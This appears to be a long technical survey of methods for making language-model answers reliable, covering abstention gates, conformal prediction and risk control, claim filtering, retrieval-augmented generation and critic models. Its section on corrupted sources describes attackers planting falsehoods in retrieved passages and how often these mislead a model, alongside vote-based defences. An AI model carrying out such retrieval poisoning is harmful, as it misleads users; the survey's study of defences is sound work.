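Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared external scores with TruthRL, a method that trains the model itself to abstain. For a fair comparison they set each gate's threshold to match TruthRL's coverage, then split selective risk r into its sources:

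r = r₀/c − G − D(1 − c)/c.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate without abstention and c is coverage. G is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number released. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the 100-question example from the first section, r₀ is 28%, c is 60%, G is zero, and 22 of the 40 withheld answers were wrong, so D is 55%. The formula gives 46.7% − 36.7% = 10%, which matches the example's selective risk.

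D averaged 59% for log-probability, 85% for semantic entropy and 84% for TruthRL across three models and three question sets. TruthRL therefore selected what to withhold about as well as a semantic-entropy gate. Its remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only for accuracy and added a probe. At matched coverage, this combination had a mean selective risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, but a probe refitted to the trained model still separated right from wrong answers about as well as before. A developer who updates the generator should therefore expect to refit the probe.

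None of these scores directly measures whether a question has an answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) adds a separate answerability score and releases an answer only if both confidence and answerability exceed their thresholds. Answerability alone was a poor guide to correctness. With models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the upper bound on the rate of wrong answers was still between 31% and 47%. The method therefore sets separate error limits for wrong answers to valid questions and for any answers to unanswerable ones.

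### Recalibration with a sigmoid

A score may rank answers well but be far too high or too low as a probability. A common remedy is to fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to a set of graded answers:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)),

where s is the original score and the fitting procedure chooses a and b to make p agree with the observed frequency of right answers.

Suppose s is the log-odds of the model's stated confidence, ln(confidence/(1 − confidence)), and the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. A stated confidence of 99% becomes 86%, and 90% becomes 65%. A gate at 75% would release both answers before recalibration but only the first afterward.

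Recalibration leaves the two answers in the same order. As long as a is positive, a higher s always gives a higher p, so the curve can never move a right answer above a wrong one that used to outrank it. The gate could have made the same decisions by keeping the original confidence and raising its threshold to about 96%. Recalibration makes the threshold meaningful, which matters when a developer bases it on how harmful an error would be, but it adds no new combinations of coverage and selective risk. Separate curves for different topics can reorder answers from different topics, because they add information about the topic.

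A fitted curve also gives only an estimate. If it assigns an answer a probability of 86%, the fit alone doesn't bound how far the true frequency of correct answers might be from 86%.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction bounds the error with a set of graded calibration questions that were not used to train the model or fit the score. The procedure is easiest to see with multiple-choice questions. For an allowed error of α, it works as follows.

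1. For each of the n calibration questions, compute a score that is high when the model finds the correct option implausible, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to that option.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, compute the score of every option and keep all those at or below the threshold.

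With 500 calibration questions and an allowed error of 10%, the position is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score.

The procedure relies on exchangeability. If the new question could have swapped places with any calibration question, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 501 positions in the combined order. It falls within the lowest 451 with probability 451/501, or just over 90%, and in those cases the set contains the correct option. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If they are uninformative, the sets become large but contain the correct option just as often.

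The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new questions. The threshold from any particular sample of 500 has a true set coverage that typically differs from 90% by about 1.3 percentage points, if the questions are independent draws. The bound doesn't apply to each topic separately, so a system could reach 90% overall with 97% on easy topics and 70% on hard ones.

### From a set to one answer

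Users usually want one answer, so a simple gate releases an option if it is the only one in the set and abstains otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 0.85, so the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the gate releases the first. If it gives them 0.55, 0.35, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains two options and the gate abstains.

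A released answer is wrong only if its set missed the correct option, so at most 10% of all questions receive a wrong answer. But if only 40% of the sets contain a single option, all the misses could be among those sets, and up to a quarter of the released answers could be wrong.

### Conformal abstention

Open-ended questions have no fixed list of options, so Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a method that doesn't need one. They directly calibrate the decision to release an answer. Their system proposes one answer and releases it if its score reaches the threshold λ. The loss is 1 if the system releases a wrong answer and 0 if it releases a right one or abstains. Raising λ can only make the system withhold more answers, so it can never increase the loss.

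This property allows them to use conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction from sets to other losses. The rule chooses the smallest λ for which

(wrong released answers + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for a wrong answer to the next question. With 500 calibration questions and α = 5%, the gate may release at most 24 wrong answers in calibration, because (24 + 1)/(500 + 1) is just under 5%. If the calibration questions and new questions are exchangeable, the expected share of new questions that receive a wrong answer is at most 5%.

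The experiments used Gemini Pro, an early Google model. On Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, the researchers allowed a 10% error rate and calibrated on 3,200 questions. In the table, selective risk is calculated from the average loss and abstention rate.

| Score | Wrong released answers, as a share of all questions | Abstention | Selective risk |
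|---|---|---|---|
| Match count | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| Expected match count | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Log-probability | 8.4% | 21.9% | 10.8% |

The expected match count is a version that uses less compute by asking the model for the number of matches in a single prompt. All three gates met the 10% limit on errors over all questions, but the log-probability gate withheld about twice as many answers as the other two. Many answers in this set are long, which makes log-probability a poor score. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, it did about as well as the match counts.

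### Errors over all questions and errors among released answers

The log-probability gate stayed within its 10% limit even though more than 10% of the answers it released were wrong, because the limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. The same limit therefore allows a higher error rate among released answers when the system answers fewer questions. With a 5% limit, a system that answers 20% of questions may be wrong in up to 5/20, or a quarter, of the answers it releases.

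Even a gate that releases answers at random can satisfy the weaker bound. If a generator is wrong 28% of the time and the gate releases 17% of its answers, fewer than 5% of all questions get a wrong answer, but the selective risk is still 28%.

In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), a policy that withheld answers to 12.3% of questions reduced the share of all questions answered wrongly by 4.2 percentage points. Selective risk, the error rate among the questions it did answer, fell by only 2.9 points. A baseline that reasons step by step and then answers was wrong on only 31% of the withheld questions, so the policy gave up about two right answers for each error it avoided.

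Selective risk is closer to what users care about, but it is harder to bound because it can rise or fall as the gate releases more answers. Suppose 2 of 10 released answers are wrong. If lowering the threshold releases one more wrong answer, selective risk rises from 20% to 27%. If lowering it further releases four right answers, the risk returns to 20%. Standard conformal risk control can bound the count of wrong answers because that count never falls as the threshold is lowered.

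One solution is to fix a short list of thresholds in advance and calculate an upper confidence bound on the risk for each. If a threshold releases 200 calibration answers and 10 are wrong, the observed risk is 5% and the 95% upper bound is about 8.3%. A developer who wants to choose freely among 20 thresholds must allow for the chance that one looks good by luck. One way to do this is to divide the bound's 5% failure probability by 20, which raises the bound to about 11%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) contrasts COIN, a method that also uses upper confidence bounds, with Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC), which is less cautious.

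LEC rewrites the selective-risk limit as a sum. With a limit of 20%, each wrong released answer adds 0.8 and each right one subtracts 0.2, so selective risk is at most 20% exactly when the expected total is zero or less. LEC then picks the most permissive threshold at which the calibration total is −1 or less. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that the true selective risk can still exceed the limit, even when the questions are independent draws. In their example, with 25 calibration questions and a 20% limit, it is 20.8%. Choosing the most permissive threshold that passes favours thresholds where the calibration total is low by chance.

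The violation is small, but it shows that the published rule doesn't provide the guarantee. Because coverage was low, with about a quarter of the answers released, an excess error of 0.2 percentage points across all questions came to 0.8 points among the released answers.

Wang and colleagues repair the rule by using one part of the data to certify a safe threshold and another to extend it. The extension can go only a limited number of calibration scores past the safe threshold. That number is proportional to the safety margin, which is coverage multiplied by the gap between the risk limit and the actual selective risk. The table shows their results at a 20% limit, with coverage first and selective risk second.

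| Questions and model | LEC | Safe threshold | Certified extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 100% / 16.0% | 67% / 5.4% | 78% / 7.8% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 64% / 20.2% | 37% / 9.9% | 39% / 10.4% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 35% / 19.9% | 0.4% / 12.2% | 0.4% / 12.2% |

The certified gates made far fewer errors than the limit allowed, but they did so by answering fewer questions. With the smaller model on TriviaQA, the system answered almost no questions. Learn then Test, an older method that applies a statistical test to each candidate threshold, had higher coverage than the certified extension in 51 of 60 comparisons. It also bounds the risk of the fitted gate with high probability, while the certified extension only bounds the average risk over calibration samples. The paper's main contribution is therefore its correction to LEC, and developers have little reason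 yet to choose the certified extension over Learn then Test.

### Dropping the least certain claims

A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among many sound ones. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses conformal prediction to remove such doubtful claims. A model splits the answer into short claims, and the system scores each one, for example by counting how many of five alternative answers also contain it. The system then drops claims that score too low and merges the rest into a new answer.

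The method sets the threshold using the score of the highest-scoring false claim in each calibration answer. Removing every claim at or below that score leaves only correct claims in the answer. The method sorts these scores and applies the usual quantile rule, so with 25 calibration answers and an allowed error of 20%, the threshold is the 21st smallest score. This guarantees that, on average, all the remaining claims are correct in at least 80% of answers.

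In GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a statement about award nominations, but kept his employer and his work as an author and teacher.

On biographies from the FActScore collection, the method raised the share of fully correct answers from about 25% to 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it raised that share by 15 percentage points by removing about a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved the same gain by removing 10%. These 2024 results come from only 50 questions per collection. With 25 questions for calibration, the measured share of correct answers had a standard deviation of 9 points across random splits.

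An answer counts as correct even if filtering has removed all its claims. If 80 of 100 outputs count as correct but 50 are empty, only 30 of the 50 non-empty outputs, or 60%, are fully correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore measure correctness among non-empty outputs separately. They found that filtering often left little useful content when they demanded high factuality.

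Later methods are designed to keep more of the answer. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) combines scores from several models and can calibrate groups of questions separately, though it acknowledges that a valid filter may keep only a few claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) treats the surviving claims as a prediction set, so its method also applies to multiple-choice questions.

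Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, object to deleting claims at all. Removing one step from a mathematical solution can make the rest useless, and a model that rewrites the remaining text may introduce new errors. Their system scores each claim assuming the earlier ones are correct, then multiplies the scores to rate the whole answer. It samples from complete answers whose rating exceeds a calibrated threshold, and it can always abstain instead. On biographies and mathematics problems, this gave more useful answers than filtering under the same error limit. The practical version of the guarantee covers sampling from a finite batch of answers the model has already produced. Abstentions count as zero loss, so this too is a bound over all questions.

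### Errors in grading the calibration data

All these bounds assume that the calibration labels are correct. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked the labels by hand for 100 answers from Temporal Sequences. F1, a common measure of word overlap, was wrong on 45 of them, and recall, a simpler measure, was wrong on 13. The researchers instead used a model to judge similarity and set its threshold so that it made only 4 mistakes. They calculate that the true error rate may exceed the measured one by up to 5 percentage points, so limiting measured errors to 10% guarantees only that true errors stay below 15%. To guarantee at most 10% true errors, the developer would have to calibrate to 5% and accept more abstention.

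Human graders can also be unreliable. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers and graded the claims themselves. Careful grading takes time, which partly explains their small samples.

### When new questions differ from the calibration questions

A change in the mix of topics can push the rate of wrong answers above its bound even if the model performs as before on each topic. Suppose the gate releases wrong answers to 5% of history questions and 30% of medical questions. If 80% of questions are about history and 20% about medicine, 10% of all questions get a wrong answer. If users start asking equal numbers of each, the figure rises to 17.5%.

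If the developer knows the new mix, they can give more weight to the calibration questions that represent it, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends for image classifiers. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses the harder case of an unknown mix and considers applying its approach to hallucination detection. Calibrating each topic separately also protects against a new mix, but every topic then needs its own graded questions. None of these methods protects against a new topic or a topic whose questions become harder.

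Deliberately chosen questions are a worse problem, because the limit applies only to the average over ordinary questions. In the earlier example, a gate with a 5% limit could release wrong answers to 24 of its 500 calibration questions. Someone who finds one such question and keeps asking it may get a wrong answer every time. A developer can calibrate on a collection of hard questions instead, but the resulting threshold will withhold more answers from ordinary users, and the bound will still cover only questions drawn from that collection.

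The system itself can also change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and trained models fixed and varied only temperature, which controls how sharply the model favours its leading options, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. For the hard multiple-choice set MMLU-Pro, they fixed the deployment settings and calibrated under each of 12 combinations of temperature and quantization. Across eight small models, mean set coverage was 90.2% when the calibration and deployment settings matched, against a target of 90%, but averaged 63.9% when they differed and was 50.8% in the worst case.

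Lowering the temperature can make a gate give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Suppose the model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 12% at temperature 1, for a score of 0.88. With a threshold of 0.90, both options stay in the set, so a gate that answers only when one option remains would abstain. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the correct option's probability to about 2% and raises its score to 0.98, which removes it from the set. The gate would then release the wrong option.

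The effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised set coverage instead. Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest repair is to calibrate every combination of settings separately and use the largest threshold. This restores the guarantee for each calibrated combination, even if it is unknown which one is in use. But a larger threshold lets more options into each set, so fewer sets contain exactly one option and the gate abstains more often. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) reports the same tradeoff for image classifiers, where adjustments reduced the loss of set coverage but made the sets larger.

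## Retrieval: evidence from outside the model

If a generator never learned a fact, a selector or gate can at best withhold the generator's answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can supply the missing fact by searching a document collection when the user asks a question and giving the generator what it finds. It also gives the user a document to check the answer against.

### From question to cited answer

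Before any question arrives, a program splits the documents into short passages and indexes them. A keyword index records which words each passage contains. An embedding index stores an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. When a question comes in, the retriever scores the passages against it and keeps the best, usually no more than 20. Some systems then use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each passage, to reorder the passages. The system puts the top passages in the prompt, and the generator writes an answer, often with citations.

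Errors in early steps carry through to the answer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) replaced some of the retrieved passages with random ones. Raising the noise level from 10% to 30% cut the share of searches that found the needed text from 71% to 56% and the answers' F1 score from 0.55 to 0.44.

### Support and truth

Suppose an assistant says how many stamps the USSR produced in 1938 and cites a catalogue. A reader can check that the catalogue gives this figure, and a program can check that a quotation matches its source, but neither check shows that the catalogue is right.

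*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) gives an example from VitaminC, a collection of claims paired with different revisions of Wikipedia paragraphs. The claim is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed on 10 February 2020. One revision gives 40,625 cases, which supports the claim, and another gives 40,627, which refutes it. A system that retrieved only one revision would have good support for its answer, whichever one it retrieved.

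To conclude that a claim is true because a source supports it, a developer has to assume something about how reliable the source is. That assumption is easy to justify when the document settles the question by definition, as a company's current refund policy does for questions about its refunds. It is much harder to justify for the open web. Google's AI Overview once suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable content on an indexed page.

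An answer can also be true when the retrieved passages don't support it, because the generator may have learned facts that the passages omit. A system that releases only supported claims will therefore withhold some correct answers.

### When the passages don't settle the question

A passage can be relevant without answering the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, use a question about the laboratory whose Room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is relevant but insufficient, while one that names CERN is sufficient. (The story about the room is a popular myth, so the sufficient passage is also wrong.)

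*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it allows a plausible answer to the question. That answer can be incorrect, so that a system can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

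To apply the definition automatically, they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example. Its judgements matched human labels in 93% of 115 cases, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. A model that checked whether the context supported the reference answer reached 83%, even though it was given the answer.

Insufficient context was common. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts, 55% of the contexts supplied with the questions were insufficient. Retrieval also made models abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%.

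Less abstention is an improvement if the models give right answers instead, and retrieval did raise accuracy overall. But when the context was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma model answered 10% of questions wrongly when given no context and 66% when given insufficient context. Questions with insufficient context may be harder, which could explain some of the increase.

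These models date from 2024, and measurements of newer ones are less informative about abstention. *RAGStress* (2026) gave five models the top five passages for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Before the researchers corrupted any passages, accuracy was 86.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, 83.1% for Qwen3-32B, 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy measures only how often a model gave the correct letter, so it doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

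### A gate that combines sufficiency with confidence

Joren and colleagues advise against abstaining whenever the context is judged insufficient, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes the model had already learned the answer in training, or the passage filled one gap in what it had learned. In other cases the question had only two possible answers and the model may have guessed.

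Their gate instead combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence, using logistic regression. This fits the same S-shaped curve as the recalibration in the previous section, but with two inputs:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(as + b + du)),

where s is the confidence and u is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise. Suppose the fit gives a = 4, b = −3 and d = 1.5. An answer with 80% confidence and insufficient context gets a probability of 55%, while one with 70% confidence and sufficient context gets 79%. The second answer now ranks above the first, which recalibrating confidence alone could never achieve.

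On HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, the combined score raised accuracy among Gemma 27B's released answers by more than 10% compared with confidence alone when the gate was at its strictest. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same questions, the gain was over 5% at about 70% coverage. The combined score made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue, where the model got only 18% of questions right and the fit gave the sufficiency label no weight.

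These benchmark results come with no bound on the error rate. A developer who wants a bound can calibrate a threshold on the combined score, provided the calibration questions go through the same retriever as users' questions.

### Conformal filtering of passages

Irrelevant passages take up space in the prompt and can distract the generator. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses split conformal prediction to remove them before they reach the generator. The method splits the retrieved documents into snippets of about 500 characters, scores each for relevance, and drops those below a threshold. The usual quantile rule sets this threshold from the scores of relevant snippets in the calibration data. If new snippets are exchangeable with the calibration ones, the filter keeps a relevant snippet with at least the chosen probability.

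The filter met its targets on two document collections. The table shows how it affected answers on one of them, NeuCLIR. F1 measures how well the answers cover a list of facts written by human assessors, and it was 0.69 without filtering.

| Relevant snippets the filter may lose | Embedding score: context removed | F1 | GPT-4o rating: context removed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 0.72 | 47% | 0.71 |
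| 10% | 35% | 0.70 | 58% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 53% | 0.68 | 58% | 0.68 |

The improvements are small, but the system also has much less text to process. Keeping a fixed number of snippets was a worse way to shorten the prompt, since keeping the top 30 removed 30% of the context but lost 24% of the relevant snippets. One weakness is that Llama 3.3-70B both labeled the snippets for relevance and wrote the answers. The researchers checked 10% of the labels by hand, but the guarantee covers only snippets Llama would label relevant.

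*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar filter on 13 question sets. Answer quality, as judged by GPT-3.5, rose by up to about 6 percentage points on some sets but fell by 9 to 16 points on three others.

They trace the failures to the retriever. The filter's threshold is based on right passages that reached the retriever's top ten, so the guarantee doesn't cover passages that never got there. If the right passage reaches the top ten for 60% of questions, a filter that keeps 90% of those passages keeps the right one for only 54% of all questions. A retriever that finds right passages more often in calibration than in use also breaks exchangeability.

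Geissler and colleagues use the share of questions for which the filter keeps at least one passage as a warning sign. With an allowed error of 10%, that share should be about 90%, but it was 61%, 76% and 83% on the three sets where answers got clearly worse. The measure needs no graded answers once the threshold is set, but it also counts questions where the filter kept only wrong passages. Adding a reranker made the filter accept passages more often, but Geissler and colleagues consider that result too optimistic because the reranker had pushed wrong passages out of the top ten. A developer who changes the retriever or the reranker therefore needs to recalibrate.

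The method bounds the chance that the filter keeps a passage from the right source. Geissler and colleagues also wrongly describe this guarantee as a 90% chance that a kept passage comes from the right source, when most of the kept passages may still be wrong. Suppose two of ten passages are right, and the filter keeps 90% of right passages and half of wrong ones. On average, it keeps 1.8 right passages and 4 wrong ones, so only 31% of the kept passages are right.

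### Evidence for and against a claim

A filter that selects only for support can hide a passage that contradicts the answer. Jenkins and Cardei therefore calibrate two sets for each claim, one of supporting passages and one of refuting passages. If the retrieved passages include real support, the first set contains at least one supporting passage with probability 1 − α. The second set has the same guarantee for refutation. In the coronavirus example, the system puts one revision in each set.

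At a 90% target, the sets on VitaminC included real support for 92% of the claims that had it and real refutation for 93%. But on average, only 45% of the passages in a support set supported the claim. On FEVER, another set of claims to check against Wikipedia, the rates of including real support and refutation fell to 83% and 82%, even though the researchers had recalibrated on FEVER claims. They suspect that differences between Wikipedia pages broke exchangeability.

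The system also decides whether each claim is supported, refuted or too uncertain to judge, but this decision has no guarantee. With a weaker scoring model, the support sets still contained real support for 88% of claims, but decision accuracy fell from 90% to 52%.

In a small trial with live retrieval, the system answered 60 questions and split its answers into 194 claims. The retrieved passages contained no evidence for or against 142 of these claims, but the system didn't abstain on any of them. This was partly because the threshold from VitaminC admitted any passage with a support probability of at least 8%, so an irrelevant passage could easily enter the support set. Such a low threshold helps keep real evidence but makes it harder to recognise when there is none. The guarantee didn't apply to these claims because it holds only if the retriever has found the evidence.

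TRAQ and C-RAG aim for guarantees about the answers themselves.

### Training a generator to abstain with passages

The generator can also learn to abstain when the retrieved passages leave it unsure. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains it to do this with reinforcement learning. It builds on TruthRL, the method from the previous section, which gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. CalibraRL changes these fixed rewards in two ways.

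First, it adjusts the reward for an answer by the model's confidence c, measured as the average probability of the generated tokens (words or word fragments). A right answer earns 1 − 0.5(1 − c)², and a wrong answer earns −1 − 0.5c². A wrong answer earns about −1.41 at 90% confidence and about −1.05 at 30%.

Second, the reward for abstaining depends on how often the model answers the same question correctly. Training samples a group of responses to each question and estimates q, the probability that the model's accuracy on that question is below 50%. Abstaining earns 0.5(2q − 1). If the group contains one right answer and four wrong ones, q is 89% under the default settings and abstaining earns 0.39. If it contains four right answers and one wrong one, abstaining earns −0.39, so the model loses points by declining a question it can usually answer.

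Zhang and colleagues trained two small models and gave every method the same five Wikipedia passages for each question. The table's coverage and selective risk are calculated from their published scores.

| Model and questions | TruthRL: coverage | Selective risk | CalibraRL: coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 53% | 37% | 39% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 87% | 22% | 76% | 20% |
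| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 47% | 48% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 57% | 45% | 54% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 79% | 24% | 79% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 47% | 49% | 45% | 41% |

With Llama, CalibraRL made fewer errors partly by answering fewer questions. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1, the two methods have almost identical average scores, 21.8 and 21.9 points per 100 questions. The results with Qwen are better evidence for CalibraRL, because coverage barely changed while selective risk fell on all three question sets. The average score with Qwen rose from 15.4 to 20.9.

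Both methods improved on prompting alone. Untrained Llama, given the same passages and told to abstain when unsure, answered 64% of Natural Questions, and 57% of those answers were wrong.

CalibraRL also reduced calibration error by 31% on average, though the trained models remained poorly calibrated on HotpotQA, with errors of about 0.34. At run time the model writes either an answer or "I don't know", without a confidence threshold, so the training provides no error bound. The training carried over unevenly to other questions. A Llama model trained on TriviaQA gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA.

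### Corrupted sources

Anyone who can publish a web page or edit a shared document may be able to get their text retrieved and passed to a generator. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, altered retrieved passages in a system built on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often the falsehoods misled it. The rate was 0.4% with no corrupted passages, 36% with one, 54% with two and 72% with three. The model is small and the system had no defences, but the results show how much damage a single corrupted passage can do when the generator reads all the passages together.

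One defence against corrupted passages is RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It generates a separate response from each passage or small group of passages and then combines the responses, so a corrupted passage can affect only the response from its own group.

A system can limit the influence of corrupt passages by answering from each passage separately and taking a vote. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and two of the ten retrieved passages are corrupt and give 1921. Five of the eight clean passages give the right year, 1912, and the other three don't mention a date, so 1912 wins by five votes to two. The two corrupt passages can add at most two votes to any answer, however the attacker words them. If the system requires at least three votes and abstains otherwise, it can't release an answer that only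 the corrupt passages support.

This guarantee assumes that no more than two passages are corrupt. To release the right answer, the system also needs enough clean passages that contain it. If there were only two, the vote would be two to two and the system would abstain. The attacker's passages may also push clean ones out of the top ten, so a question that would have had four votes for 1912 before the attack could be left with two.

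Clean passages can be wrong too. If three honest websites had copied the date 1921 from one another, it would have five votes. The vote protects against a limited number of corrupted passages, but not against a mistake that many sources share.

Answers in words are harder to count than dates, because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG therefore counts each keyword at most once per response and gives the generator only the frequent ones to write the final answer. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG got 71% of questions right without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay right whatever the corrupted passages contained. Their tests focus on attacks that corrupt one passage in ten. Answers without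 a proof may still withstand many attacks. In tests, RobustRAG cut the success rate of known attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the original text. It also gets a separate answer from each document, but then uses a model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It selects the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, favouring higher-ranked documents in a tie, and gives that set to the generator. If the contradiction detector were perfect, the method would work whenever fewer than half of the documents were corrupt. With two corrupt documents out of ten, for example, it would keep the eight clean ones and drop the other two.

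Real detectors make mistakes, and the theorem that allows for them is much more restrictive. It permits at most one corrupt document in five, so two in ten is the limit. With eight clean documents, the detector must also find false contradictions in fewer than 6.25% of pairs of clean answers. The detector that Shen and colleagues used has an error rate of about 9% on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests measure a slightly different task, but they give little reason to think the condition holds. The theorem also applies only when the number of documents is "large enough", so it gives no failure probability for ten documents.

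The detector can help only if answers from clean and corrupt documents contradict each other. Shen and colleagues argue that a targeted attack must cause such a contradiction to succeed, since its purpose is to change the answer. But a clean document that doesn't address the question may not contradict anything, and then it can't help exclude the corrupt ones.

Getting an answer from each passage requires many calls to the generator. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining the passages before the generator runs. It forms many small subsets of the passages, represents each subset by its embeddings, and looks for the tightest cluster containing more than half of the subsets. It then gives the generator a weighted average of the embeddings from the subset at the centre of that cluster.

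The method requires most subsets to be free of corrupt passages. With two corrupt passages in ten, pairs meet this condition because 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, but groups of three do not, because only 56 of 120 are clean. In tests on MS MARCO, a set of search questions, with 20% of the passages poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%.

The proof bounds how far corrupt passages can move the combined embedding, but not how much the generator's answer can change. Two passages that differ only in a date may have very similar embeddings, so even a small shift could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

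## Critics: models that check another model's answer

A generator can misread a page even when the retriever has found the right one. A critic can catch many such errors, but the error rate of the released answers also depends on the generator's own error rate.

### What a critic adds

Suppose a generator is right with probability p. The critic accepts right answers at a rate s and wrong ones at a rate f. A share ps of all answers is then right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted, so a released answer is right with probability

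ps/(ps + (1 − p)f).

If a critic accepts 90% of correct answers (s = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2), and 60% of the generator's answers are correct (p = 0.6), then 0.54/0.62, or 87%, of the released answers are correct. On harder questions, where p is 0.1, a critic with the same acceptance rates releases answers of which only 0.09/0.27, or 33%, are correct.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by s/f, which is 4.5 here, so if p is low, the probability after acceptance is still fairly low. To reach 99% from p = 0.6, the critic would need an s/f of 66, and from p = 0.1 it would need 891. A critic that accepts 90% of right answers (s = 0.9) would reach 891 only if it accepted about 0.1% of wrong ones (f = 0.001). To establish that rate with 95% confidence, a developer would have to test the critic on about 3,000 wrong answers and see it reject them all.

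A critic therefore provides no guarantee on its own. As with any other gate, the guarantee has to come from grading a sample of the whole system's answers.

Measured values of s and f vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such critics, reports that a language model checking answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A specialised scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The table applies the formula to these rates.

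| Critic | s | f | Released answers right at p = 0.6 | Coverage | Released answers right at p = 0.1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 20% | 87% | 62% | 33% | 27% |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 84% | 34% | 79% | 64% | 22% | 39% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 61% | 2% | 98% | 37% | 77% | 8% |

The last row may be too favourable, because researchers made the wrong answers in that test by corrupting right ones. A generator's own mistakes can be harder to spot.

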